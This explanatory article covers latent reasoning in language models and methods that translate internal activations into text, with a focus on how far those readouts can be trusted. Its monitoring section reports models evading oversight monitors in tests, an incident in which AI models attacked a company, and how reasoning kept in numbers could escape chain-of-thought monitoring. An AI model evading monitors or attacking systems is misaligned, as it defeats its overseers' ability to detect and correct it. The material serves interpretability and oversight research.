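# Translating a model's latent reasoning into natural language, and how far the translations can be trusted

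## Latent reasoning and what it means to translate it

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a language model carries out in lists of numbers, without putting the intermediate steps into words. Several research groups have deliberately built models that work this way. Others have trained a second language model to translate the numbers into readable sentences, but those sentences can sound right while describing steps the first model never took. To judge the translations, a reader needs some idea of what the numbers are and what would make a translation correct.

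### States and forward passes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then go up through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes into every list some information from earlier positions in the text, transforms the result and hands it to the layer above. The list that a model holds at one layer and one position is a *state*, or activation. One trip up the stack is a *forward pass*. At the top, the model multiplies the last state h by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

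P(next token) = softmax(W h)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Since the stack has a fixed number of layers, a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass. The usual remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out a step that becomes part of the input to later passes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a math problem. Even an ordinary model still does some reasoning between one token and the next. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that, with no written steps, models like GPT-5.5 correctly answer about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

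### Keeping the reasoning in states

Turning a state into a token reduces thousands of numbers to one word, which discards most of the information in the state. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this conversion. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, where the last state at one position becomes the input at the next, in place of the numbers that normally represent a word. A state fed back this way is called a *continuous thought*. After a set number of continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back to words, and it writes its answer.

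Training starts with ordinary written solutions. The researchers then replace the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts, then do the same for the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in words. At every stage, they score the model only on the remaining text. As Hao and colleagues point out, this trains a continuous thought to help predict what comes later. It does not train the thought to be a compressed copy of the deleted step, so the thought may not correspond to any particular sentence. On GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the small model GPT-2 scored 34.1% with Coconut, compared with 16.5% when answering directly and 42.9% with written steps.

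CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, keeps the feedback and changes the training. One model does two tasks. In the teacher task it learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. In the student task it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and answers. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD

The last term is the average absolute difference between the student's and teacher's states across all layers, measured only at the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher's states reflect all the written reasoning before them, and the student has to reach similar states without that reasoning. GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% it scored with written steps. Without the last term, its score fell to 24.5%. Here too, the training doesn't specify what any individual thought should contain.

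*Recurrent-depth* models, also called looped models, add computation in a different place. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. A few layers (the prelude P) turn the input x into numbers e. A block of layers R then runs over and over on its own output, and a few final layers (the coda C) produce the word probabilities p:

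e = P(x), s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), p = C(s_r)

The starting state s_0 is random noise, and r is the number of loops. Huginn has eight real layers: two in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro family of smaller models, which loop four times. Coconut and CODI add positions to the sequence for continuous thoughts, whereas a looped model does its extra computation at an ordinary token's position, before producing the next token. It can therefore loop and still write a chain of thought.

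### Reading a state with the model's own vocabulary

In Coconut a continuous thought never has to pass through the output matrix W, but nothing stops a researcher from doing the multiplication anyway and listing the tokens with the highest scores. This is *vocabulary projection*, or the logit lens, and it needs no trained translator. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give a nice example from a Coconut model. Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? The model answered 70, correctly, and its latent states projected to tokens like these:

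| Latent state | Some of its ten closest tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10, 30 |
| 1 | 30, 20, 300 |
| 2 | whereas, plus |
| 3 | 5, 8, 20 |
| 4 | 40, 44, 4 |
| 5 | 30, 332 |
| 6 | 70, 74, 370 |

A reader who knows the question can easily read these entries as 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70, but only by supplying the multiplication signs and ignoring the 332 and the "whereas". With ten tokens per state, a match could fairly easily occur by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched the projections for solutions to unrelated problems as a baseline.

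One word is not enough to translate a reasoning step, because a step relates several things and a word names only one of them. For example, "40" is only the result of the step "eight sudokus at five minutes each take 40 minutes."

A state may also hold more than one result. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a problem as a graph of small computations. They prove that written reasoning can work through the graph node by node, in a number of steps proportional to its size, while a large enough latent model can compute all the nodes at one level together, so it needs only one round per level. Carmen's problem has three operations but only two levels, since neither multiplication depends on the other. In principle, one state could carry both 30 and 40. (In the table they appear in separate states, so this model does not seem to have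 computed them together.) Hao and colleagues believe that Coconut does something similar on logic puzzles, with one thought holding several candidate next steps. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, consider it unclear whether language models do this in practice, despite theoretical arguments that they could.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the projected words leave things out. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on written reasoning that contained only the sort of intermediate results they could decode from CODI's thoughts. It scored 34.0%, and 35.7% when they added the operators, well short of CODI's 43.7%. They conclude that CODI learns something richer than the decoded words. That may be right, but the models also learned in different ways, which could explain the gap.

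*Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied projection to Huginn on arithmetic and found little evidence of structured hidden steps, without ruling them out. Projection may miss such steps because the output matrix is meant to turn finished states into next words, and a state partway through a computation need not lie close to any word.

### Plausible, encoded, used

These limits are the reason for training a *translator*, a language model that takes a state as input and writes whole sentences about it. The text it writes is a *readout*, and the model that the state came from is the *target model*. A sentence can express a relation, two results at once, or a doubt, but it can also be wrong in ways that a list of ten tokens cannot. When people call a readout "good", they often conflate three properties that are better kept separate.

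In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues gave a CODI model this problem: A team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each current member recruits 2 people. How big is the team? Suppose a translator produces the readout "3 plus 5 makes 8, they bring in 16 more, total 24."

The readout is *plausible* if a reader believes it. Anyone who can do the sum will believe this one, but they could also have written it without examining the model's states, so plausibility is very weak evidence here.

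The readout's content is *encoded* if the latent states contain it. Vocabulary projection suggests that they contain most of it, since 8 shows up strongly at the third latent state and 16 at the fifth. The total, 24, does not show up, because the written solutions that CODI trains on leave out the final step. The readout's statement about the total is true, but it would therefore have to come from somewhere other than these states.

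A latent state's content is *used* if the model's answer depends on it. Projection cannot show whether it does, and Cywinski and colleagues call it "suggestive but not causal". The intermediate values had high probability even on problems the model got wrong. To test whether the answer depended on the fifth state, they replaced that state with an average taken from problems with a different intermediate value. The answer changed to the one implied by the new value much more often than when they inserted a random vector. Most of the time it still did not change, perhaps because the original numbers were still in the prompt.

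Encoded and used can come apart badly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short by inserting the end marker early. On two sets of logic puzzles the Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any of their latent states to reach the answer they would have given anyway. On GSM8k they did need some. A perfect translation of a state from one of the logic puzzles would be accurate about the state and still be a poor explanation of the answer. (The models might do some real work in those states when allowed to run on. The experiment shows that the states are unnecessary, which is a bit less than showing that they are idle.)

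A readout is *faithful* if its content is encoded in the state and, where it claims to explain an answer, the target model also uses that content to reach that answer. *Confabulation* is fluent, plausible content that does not come from what the state encodes. A confabulated readout can still be correct. A translator that infers the question and does the arithmetic itself will often get the number 8 right, but its readout will sound just as confident when the target model computed something else. Cywinski and colleagues suspect that models trained without written examples to imitate may develop much stranger representations. A faithful readout of those could look like nonsense, and someone who keeps only the sensible-looking readouts would discard it.

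### Monitoring and the models now in use

People want readouts mainly to monitor models. When a model writes out its steps, a person or another program can read them and spot problems. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that this has been effective for detecting misbehavior, but warn that changes in training or scale could make it stop working. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. A model that did all its reasoning in continuous thoughts would leave no such record.

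Written reasoning can also omit or disguise things. Its advantage over a readout is that the model takes its own written words back in as input, so they are at least part of the computation. The target model never receives the readout.

As of September 2026, the leading deployed models still did their extended reasoning in words, as far as outsiders could tell. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from the start of that month, reported that no publicly available model was known to replace written reasoning with a stream of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released soon afterwards, is the partial exception. According to Kahn, part of Astra's architecture uses recurrent depth, which loops through the same layers, and OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping so that the reasoning stays legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist,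 Jakub Pachocki, as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as a bigger ordinary model would, but does not by itself suppress visible reasoning.

Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors, largely in tests where they were instructed to try. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on the architecture, so the looping may not be the main cause.

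Some researchers worry more that a company could train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later with little extra training. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. In published research, the number of loops has mostly fallen as models have grown. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter looped model from July 2026, uses two.

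## How the translators are built and trained

A translator has to take a state as input, whereas language models normally take words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and if the translator is a copy of the target model, these lists have the same length as the target model's states. A researcher can therefore put a placeholder word in the translator's prompt and replace the placeholder's numbers with the state. The layers above then process the state along with the rest of the prompt.

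All the translators below take in states in roughly this way. They differ mainly in what, if anything, researchers train them to write. Researchers built them for ordinary states from models that reason in words. A continuous thought is also a list of numbers of the right length, so the mechanics should carry over fairly easily, but the training data may not.

### Patching a state into a prompt

An untrained model can already do some translating. The method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe has four steps:

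1. Run a model on a source prompt and save the state h at one layer and one position.
2. If necessary, transform the state with a function f.
3. Run a model on a second prompt, up to some chosen layer.
4. At that layer, replace the placeholder's state with f(h), then let the model finish its run and write a continuation.

The second prompt determines what the readout will be about. If the saved state comes from the name of a country, patching it over the X in "The capital of X is" tests whether the capital can be recovered from that state. "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has worked out who or what a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a similar prompt on the last word of "Alexander the Great", taking the state from successively higher layers. The early readouts were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after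 that.

Vocabulary projection is a special case of this method in which the function f leaves the state unchanged and the placeholder sits in the last layer, so the only remaining step is to multiply by the output matrix. Patching into a lower layer leaves many more layers to process the state, which lets the method produce a whole sentence, but those layers can also add information. If the capital prompt continues with "Paris", the state may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only "France", with the later layers supplying the capital from the model's knowledge of geography. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show that the state itself held all the information in the readout. However, nothing else from the source prompt can enter the readout, because the researchers carry over only the state.

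The model that describes the states can be different from the one that produced them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a 13-billion-parameter model to describe the states of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which improved the descriptions. The two models' states don't match, so here f has to be a mapping that the researchers fit beforehand.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, arrived at nearly the same design by starting from chat models' ability to summarize messages. Their prompt contains a user message made up of a placeholder repeated five times, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At the third layer, they overwrite all five placeholders with copies of one state. The model then continues the reply as if the state were the user's message.

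They noticed that the model often kept writing past the point where the state had anything to contribute. For example, a state might produce the readout "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it encodes only "Mount Everest". To separate the two parts, they gave each token t_i in the readout a relevancy score:

score(t_i) = P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens, state) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

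"Everest" should score high, while "tourist attraction" should score low because it is a fairly likely continuation once "Mount Everest" appears in the text, with or without the state. This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it measures only whether the state made a word more likely, not whether the state encodes that word. For example, a state that encodes only "France" could also make "Paris" much more likely.

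Both methods work only if a model's early layers can handle a state from a much later layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that they can because each layer adds its output to a running total, so all the layers share something like a common format. The match is evidently imperfect. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) calls untrained methods "often brittle" because states and ordinary word inputs have different distributions, and it trains the translator to address this.

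### LatentQA: hiding an instruction and asking about it

Training a translator requires latent states paired with correct text about them. Pan and colleagues created these pairs by adding information to the target model's prompt and then asking the translator about it. They call the task LatentQA (question answering about latent states) and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning.

Each example starts with a three-part dialogue. In one, a hidden instruction tells the assistant to show a little triumphant hubris. The user then mentions feeling hesitant about some ambitious goals, and the assistant replies that it surpassed its own last goal without breaking a sweat. Because the researchers know the instruction, they can write questions with known answers. For example, they can ask how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the answer is that it will do so with an air of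 superiority and ease.

OpenAI's model o1-preview generated the instructions, the dialogues and the questions with their answers. The full set has 16,732 examples: 4,670 in which the instruction sets a goal, 3,359 in which it sets a persona, and 8,703 in which it supplies information for the model to use. Training on one of them goes like this:

1. Run the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the dialogue and save the states at layer 15, about halfway up.
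2. Insert those states at layer 0 of the translator, which starts out as a copy of the target model, and put the question after them.
3. Adjust the translator to increase log P(answer | states, question).

The researchers chose the two layers by trying different combinations. They argue that the middle layers carry the most meaning, and that inserting the states at the bottom gives the translator as many layers as possible to process them. The mismatch between the layers matters less than it did for SelfIE because the translator can learn to handle it.

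If the translator always received the states from the instruction itself, it could read off the instruction word by word, because each state retains much information about the word at its own position. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the states from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. These states still carry traces of the instruction because each position in a language model draws on the positions before it. To answer correctly, the translator has to detect how the instruction affected the model's processing of an innocuous message.

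Llama did not always follow the hidden instruction, so in the original version of their work, Pan and colleagues had the more capable o1-preview write the replies as well. For the published version, they report using both this approach and more emphatic instructions. In some training examples, the target model therefore processed a boastful reply written by another model instead of writing one itself. This matters for how far to trust the answers, because they are correct about the instruction, but the researchers assume that the target model's states reflect it.

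### Activation Oracles: many tasks at once

LatentQA's examples are all of one type, which may limit what its translator can do. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question-and-answer format but makes the training much broader. An Activation Oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each state, and a question, for example, "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The prompt can include any number of states.

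The oracle adds each state to the placeholder's own numbers instead of replacing them. After the second layer, if h_i is what the oracle holds at placeholder i and v_i is the state from the target model, the new value is

h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales the state to the same length as whatever was already there. Its direction survives and its original length does not, so one oracle can accept states from different layers, or even the difference between two models' states, without any adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues had first tried replacement, as in LatentQA. With insertion after the second layer, the numbers at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

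The oracle learns from about a million examples:

| Training task | Examples | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the text just before or after the states | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes/no question about the text | 336,000 | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Answer a question about a hidden instruction | 64,000 | The LatentQA data |

The text for the largest task comes in equal parts from web pages and chat logs. Half the examples supply a single state, and the rest supply a run of up to 50. The oracle must produce up to 50 tokens of the neighbouring text. The paper's main text gives both limits as 20, but its more detailed appendix gives 50. These tokens never overlap with the positions of the states, so the oracle can't do the task just by copying out the word at each position. The task is attractive because it works with any text and needs no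 labelling.

The yes/no questions cover things like sentiment, verb tense, and whether a statement is true. In two-thirds of these examples, the oracle receives only one state, from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this because an oracle that receives every state can often reconstruct the original text and answer from that. This shortcut, called *input inversion* or text inversion, makes the oracle little better than a model that reads the prompt.

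The researchers limit input inversion in one task, but 60% of the training examples explicitly teach the oracle to recover text from states. With the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on this mix did better on most of their evaluations than one trained only on questions. But this training also gives the oracle a lot of practice at reconstructing prompts, and it may well reconstruct the prompt when someone asks it about reasoning.

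For the open models, Karvonen and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, which takes little compute (10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one). The states come from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up. The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 trains all the weights, uses only one middle layer, replaces the placeholder's numbers at the bottom layer instead of adding to them, and recovers only earlier text. Its results are therefore not strictly comparable with those from the open-model oracles. None of the oracles learned to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when the state doesn't support one.

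Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blame the LatentQA examples. They think the answers are often hard to retrieve from the states, so training on them may directly encourage guessing. They also object that the questions concern details of the prompt, while people want to know about the model's reasoning.

Their replacement uses the target model's own written chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the chain at some point and writes a question about what comes after the split. Its instructions call for a question that is hard to answer from the text before the split but plausibly answerable from the model's states on that text. The oracle receives those states and has to answer the question, which might be, for instance, why the model is about to backtrack.

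Bauer and colleagues also took states from five neighbouring layers, used text that the target model had generated itself, and doubled the insertion strength. The new questions produced the largest single gain on their benchmark. The design clearly improves the oracle's training tasks, but Sonnet has access only to text, so it has to guess which facts about the later reasoning were already present in the earlier states.

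### Natural language autoencoders: translating there and back

One way to check a translation into an unfamiliar language is to have someone else translate it back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method from Anthropic based on this idea. A verbalizer writes text about a model's internal state, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, calls this a "round trip".

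The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its fixed prompt presents it as an AI researcher and asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, which takes the place of a placeholder at the input. There is one state per readout and no question about anything in particular. The developers multiply the state by a large constant first, probably because this helps it pass through the early layers without too much change. (A good rule of thumb is to make the state about as long as the 75th percentile of states at its original layer.)

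If the state came from layer l, the reconstructor is a copy of only the first l layers of the target model. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a learned linear transformation (with an added constant) converts its state at the final token into a guess at the original. Writing h for the original state, z for the text and AR(z) for the guess, both parts train to reduce the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

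The states are scaled to length 1 first. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average state h̄. This gives the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and rebuilding from the readouts gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means rebuilding from the text was no more accurate than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means the reconstructor rebuilt every state perfectly.

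If training started from two copies of the target model, the verbalizer would write nonsense, because it has never received a state from the model's middle layers in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, for which they cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each one. They ask Claude to identify the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage stops.

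One passage, about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", partway through the name of a chronicle. In its description, Claude writes that the name needs completing as "Joseon", that the account is moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the passage is in the style of a formal history. The verbalizer learns to write this description from the target model's state at the last token of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce that state from the description. After this stage, the FVE is usually around 0.3 to 0.4.

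Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the descriptions from Claude play no further direct part. For the open models, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of states from the target model.
2. Have the verbalizer write several different texts for each state.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the state from each text, and give the text a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make the texts with above-average rewards for their state more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started version.
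5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its guesses from these same texts come closer to the original states.

By the end of training, the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount. The team also released trained autoencoders for several open models. The developer kitft lists an FVE of 0.752 on the training data for one that reads a 7-billion-parameter model (*nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*). Another team, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), repeated the training on three open models and reached about 0.75 (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*).

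Autoencoders need far more compute than oracles. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The autoencoder also generates a readout of about 500 tokens for every state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

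The loss does not reward text for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The readability comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it, and the finished readouts still have the short paragraphs and topic headings of Claude's descriptions. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructor can extract a lot of information about the state from the text, but a human reading the same text may extract something else.

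Chalnev independently developed a very similar system. In Chalnev (2026), *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, the target model is Qwen3-8B and the decoder, which corresponds to the verbalizer, takes in its state the way an Activation Oracle does. The warm-up used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby text, with no descriptions from Claude. Then came 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four candidate texts per state and at most 128 tokens in each. Chalnev scored the rebuilt states by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is almost the same measure as Anthropic's, because for two vectors of length 1,

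‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

Chalnev suspects that the warm-up matters a lot. Whether the decoder begins by guessing the original text or by writing descriptions, the reconstructor will learn to work from that kind of output, and further training will reinforce it.

### What a squared error can miss

The squared error also has a more technical weakness, which Lek and colleagues explain with a toy example. Suppose that a state can be any of four arrows of length 1 (up, down, left or right), all equally likely, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This is true and rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, and left and right average out to zero. In general, the lowest error it can achieve on average with a guess of length 1 is

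2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the states that fit the text, weighted by how likely they are. With "horizontal" the average is zero and the error is 2. With no text at all the average is also zero, and the error is also 2. The verbalizer gets no credit for its correct statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the state, and trains it to remove the noise. If the true arrow points right and the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to work out that the arrow points right, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. Real states are unlikely to cancel out so neatly, but any text that narrows down the possibilities without shifting their average has the same problem. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported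 claims. It still rewards text for helping to predict the state, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this could include false text.

### What each translator sees

The designs overlap more than their names suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into question-answering oracles by training them further on the LatentQA data. Starting instead from a model trained to recover nearby text often worked about as well and took less compute. Researchers can easily swap parts between designs. For example, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reran Patchscopes, SelfIE, LatentQA and Activation Oracles on the same input, a single state from the last token of a text. It also included a translator whose training starts with a small adapter in front of a frozen language model.

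In their original forms, the translators compare as follows:

| Translator | States per readout | Question | Source of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One | Any prompt the researcher writes | None, as there is no training |
| SelfIE | One, copied to five positions | A request for a summary | None, as there is no training |
| LatentQA | All those from part of a dialogue | Yes | o1-preview's answers about a hidden instruction |
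| Activation Oracles | One or many | Yes | Nearby text, existing datasets and the LatentQA data |
| Natural language autoencoders | One | No, only a fixed request | Claude's descriptions of the text, then reward for rebuilding the state |
| Chalnev's version | One | No, after the warm-up | LatentQA data and nearby text, then reward for rebuilding the state |

A readout's value as evidence depends partly on whether it answers a question. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the target model believes the user is Russian, the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is stronger evidence when a verbalizer mentions Russian without being asked. That seems right, although what the verbalizer has inferred about the prompt can still influence its output. The drawback is that researchers can't direct a verbalizer to the topic they want to investigate.

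### The labelling problem

Chalnev writes, "There's no labeled dataset of activations paired with their descriptions." All the training text in the table (the hidden instruction, the nearby words, the sentiment of a review and Claude's account of a passage) consists of facts or guesses about text, which someone could write down without running the target model. The researchers pair it with the model's states in the hope that the states contain the same information.

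The model's state often contains the information the translator is trained to report, but training proceeds in the same way when it doesn't. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to talk like a pirate, and by the end of the user's message the state retains no trace of it. Training still pushes the translator towards "like a pirate", and the only way to reduce the loss is to get better at guessing what sort of answer usually follows that sort of question. The translator therefore learns both to read states and to make educated guesses, but it isn't trained to label which is which. Pan and colleagues recognized the risk in 2024, when they listed training on states without "ground truth labels" as a possible cause of hallucination. In the published version, they argue that a translator that was making things up could not do so well on their tests. Those results are good evidence that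 the translator doesn't make everything up, but they are less help in judging an individual answer that nobody can check.

The problem is worse for latent reasoning. For example, training a translator on the fourth latent state in the Coconut model's solution to Carmen's crossword and sudoku problem would require knowing what that state contributes. One possible label is the written step that the state replaced, such as "8 × 5 = 40", but the state may not correspond to that step. A translator trained on such labels would learn to produce steps from written solutions, and would probably keep producing them even if the model had found the answer another way.

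The tokens from vocabulary projection could also serve as labels, but then the translator would learn only what projection already shows. Bauer and colleagues' method depends on the target model writing down its later reasoning, and a model that goes straight from continuous thoughts to a short answer leaves very little written reasoning to ask about. This limitation matters because they expect oracles to be particularly valuable for latent-reasoning models.

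Rebuilding the state looks like the best solution, since the reconstruction can be checked against the original state, even when that state is a continuous thought. But the warm start still needs a source of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. For an ordinary state, Claude at least has the passage that the target model was processing, but for a continuous thought it would have only the question and perhaps the final answer, and would have to imagine everything in between.

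Some states may also have no good label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", stored in a form that a model can use but can't put into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior, which may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. They don't know how much this limits their method. Such states seem likely in a latent-reasoning model, because its intermediate steps never have to become words.

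## Why a fluent readout can be wrong

A translator's guesses sound as confident as what it has read from a state. Identifying where the words in a readout can come from helps us work out when those guesses will mislead a reader.

### Four sources

Suppose a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, and a model has to give the total without writing out any steps. A translator takes one of the model's states and writes "12 × 5 = 60".

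Suppose a prompt describes 5 boxes of 12 pencils, and the readout says the model is multiplying 12 by 5 to get 60. In the best case, the model computed 60, its latent state encodes the result, and the translator read it there. But the state also retains much of the prompt, so the translator may have recovered the 12 and the 5 and multiplied them itself. This is called input inversion, and it is hard to classify because the translator did read the state but found no reasoning in it. The translator may also have learned from the state only that the text was about boxes of pencils, and guessed from general knowledge that a box holds a dozen. Finally, the researcher's question may have supplied the content, since "Is the model multiplying 12 by 5?" already contains most of the readout.

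Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, illustrate the problem by asking a translator which country someone called Alice comes from. The answer is useful if it reflects what the target model has learned about Alice. But the translator may recover only her name from the target's internal state and then answer from its own knowledge. Nobody will notice if the two models have learned the same things, which they usually have, because most translators start out as copies of their targets. Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

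Sometimes the translator's prior determines the whole readout. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle asked for the answers to arithmetic problems gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem. More often the translator fills in details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. One translator might write only that an award ceremony took place, and another might name the wrong host. The paper lists several possible causes besides the prior, such as too little training data or a poor match between the state and the translator. A reader who has only the readout can't tell which cause produced the error.

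The wording of the question can greatly affect the oracle's accuracy. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a check in which the states covered words where the target model had already committed to an answer, so the task should have been easy. With the same states, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" However, the last question names the two possible answers, and random guessing between them would get about 8 of 16 right, so much of the improvement may not come from better reading.

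One remedy is to separate reading the model's state from answering questions about it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the translator first writes out whatever text it can recover, and a second model answers questions from that text alone. A researcher can then check the recovered text before relying on the answer. The design still depends on input inversion, but makes it the translator's explicit and only task.

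### Weighing a guess against a state

Bayes' rule gives a fairly good account of how these sources combine. Training on labelled examples rewards a translator for giving the correct text a high probability, and the best it can do is to match how often each text goes with a given state in the training data. That probability is

P(text | state) ∝ P(text) × P(state | text)

Here P(text) is the translator's prior, the probability that it would write the text without any information from the state. P(state | text) is how likely this state would be if the text were correct. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each candidate text given the state is the product of these two numbers, scaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

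Natural language autoencoders arrive at something similar by another route. If π₀ is the warm-started verbalizer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(z | h) ∝ π₀(z | h) × exp(−‖h − AR(z)‖² / β)

The warm-started verbalizer takes the place of the prior, and the exponential takes the place of P(state | text) because it shrinks as the rebuilt state gets further from the original. Real training only approximates either formula, but the formulas are good enough to work out how strong the evidence in a state has to be.

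People may read in much the same way. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the same rule to human readers, using a language model for the prior. Many people accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to work out what it means. The proposed explanation is that they infer a more likely sentence that the writer could have intended.

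Now suppose the model has made a mistake about the pencils and its state encodes 72, as if there were six boxes. The translator trained on many correct solutions, so its prior is 0.9 for "60" and 0.1 for "72" (ignoring other numbers). The state is three times as likely to occur when the model has computed 72 as when it has computed 60.

| Readout | Prior | Relative likelihood of the state | Product | Final probability |
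|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| "72" | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

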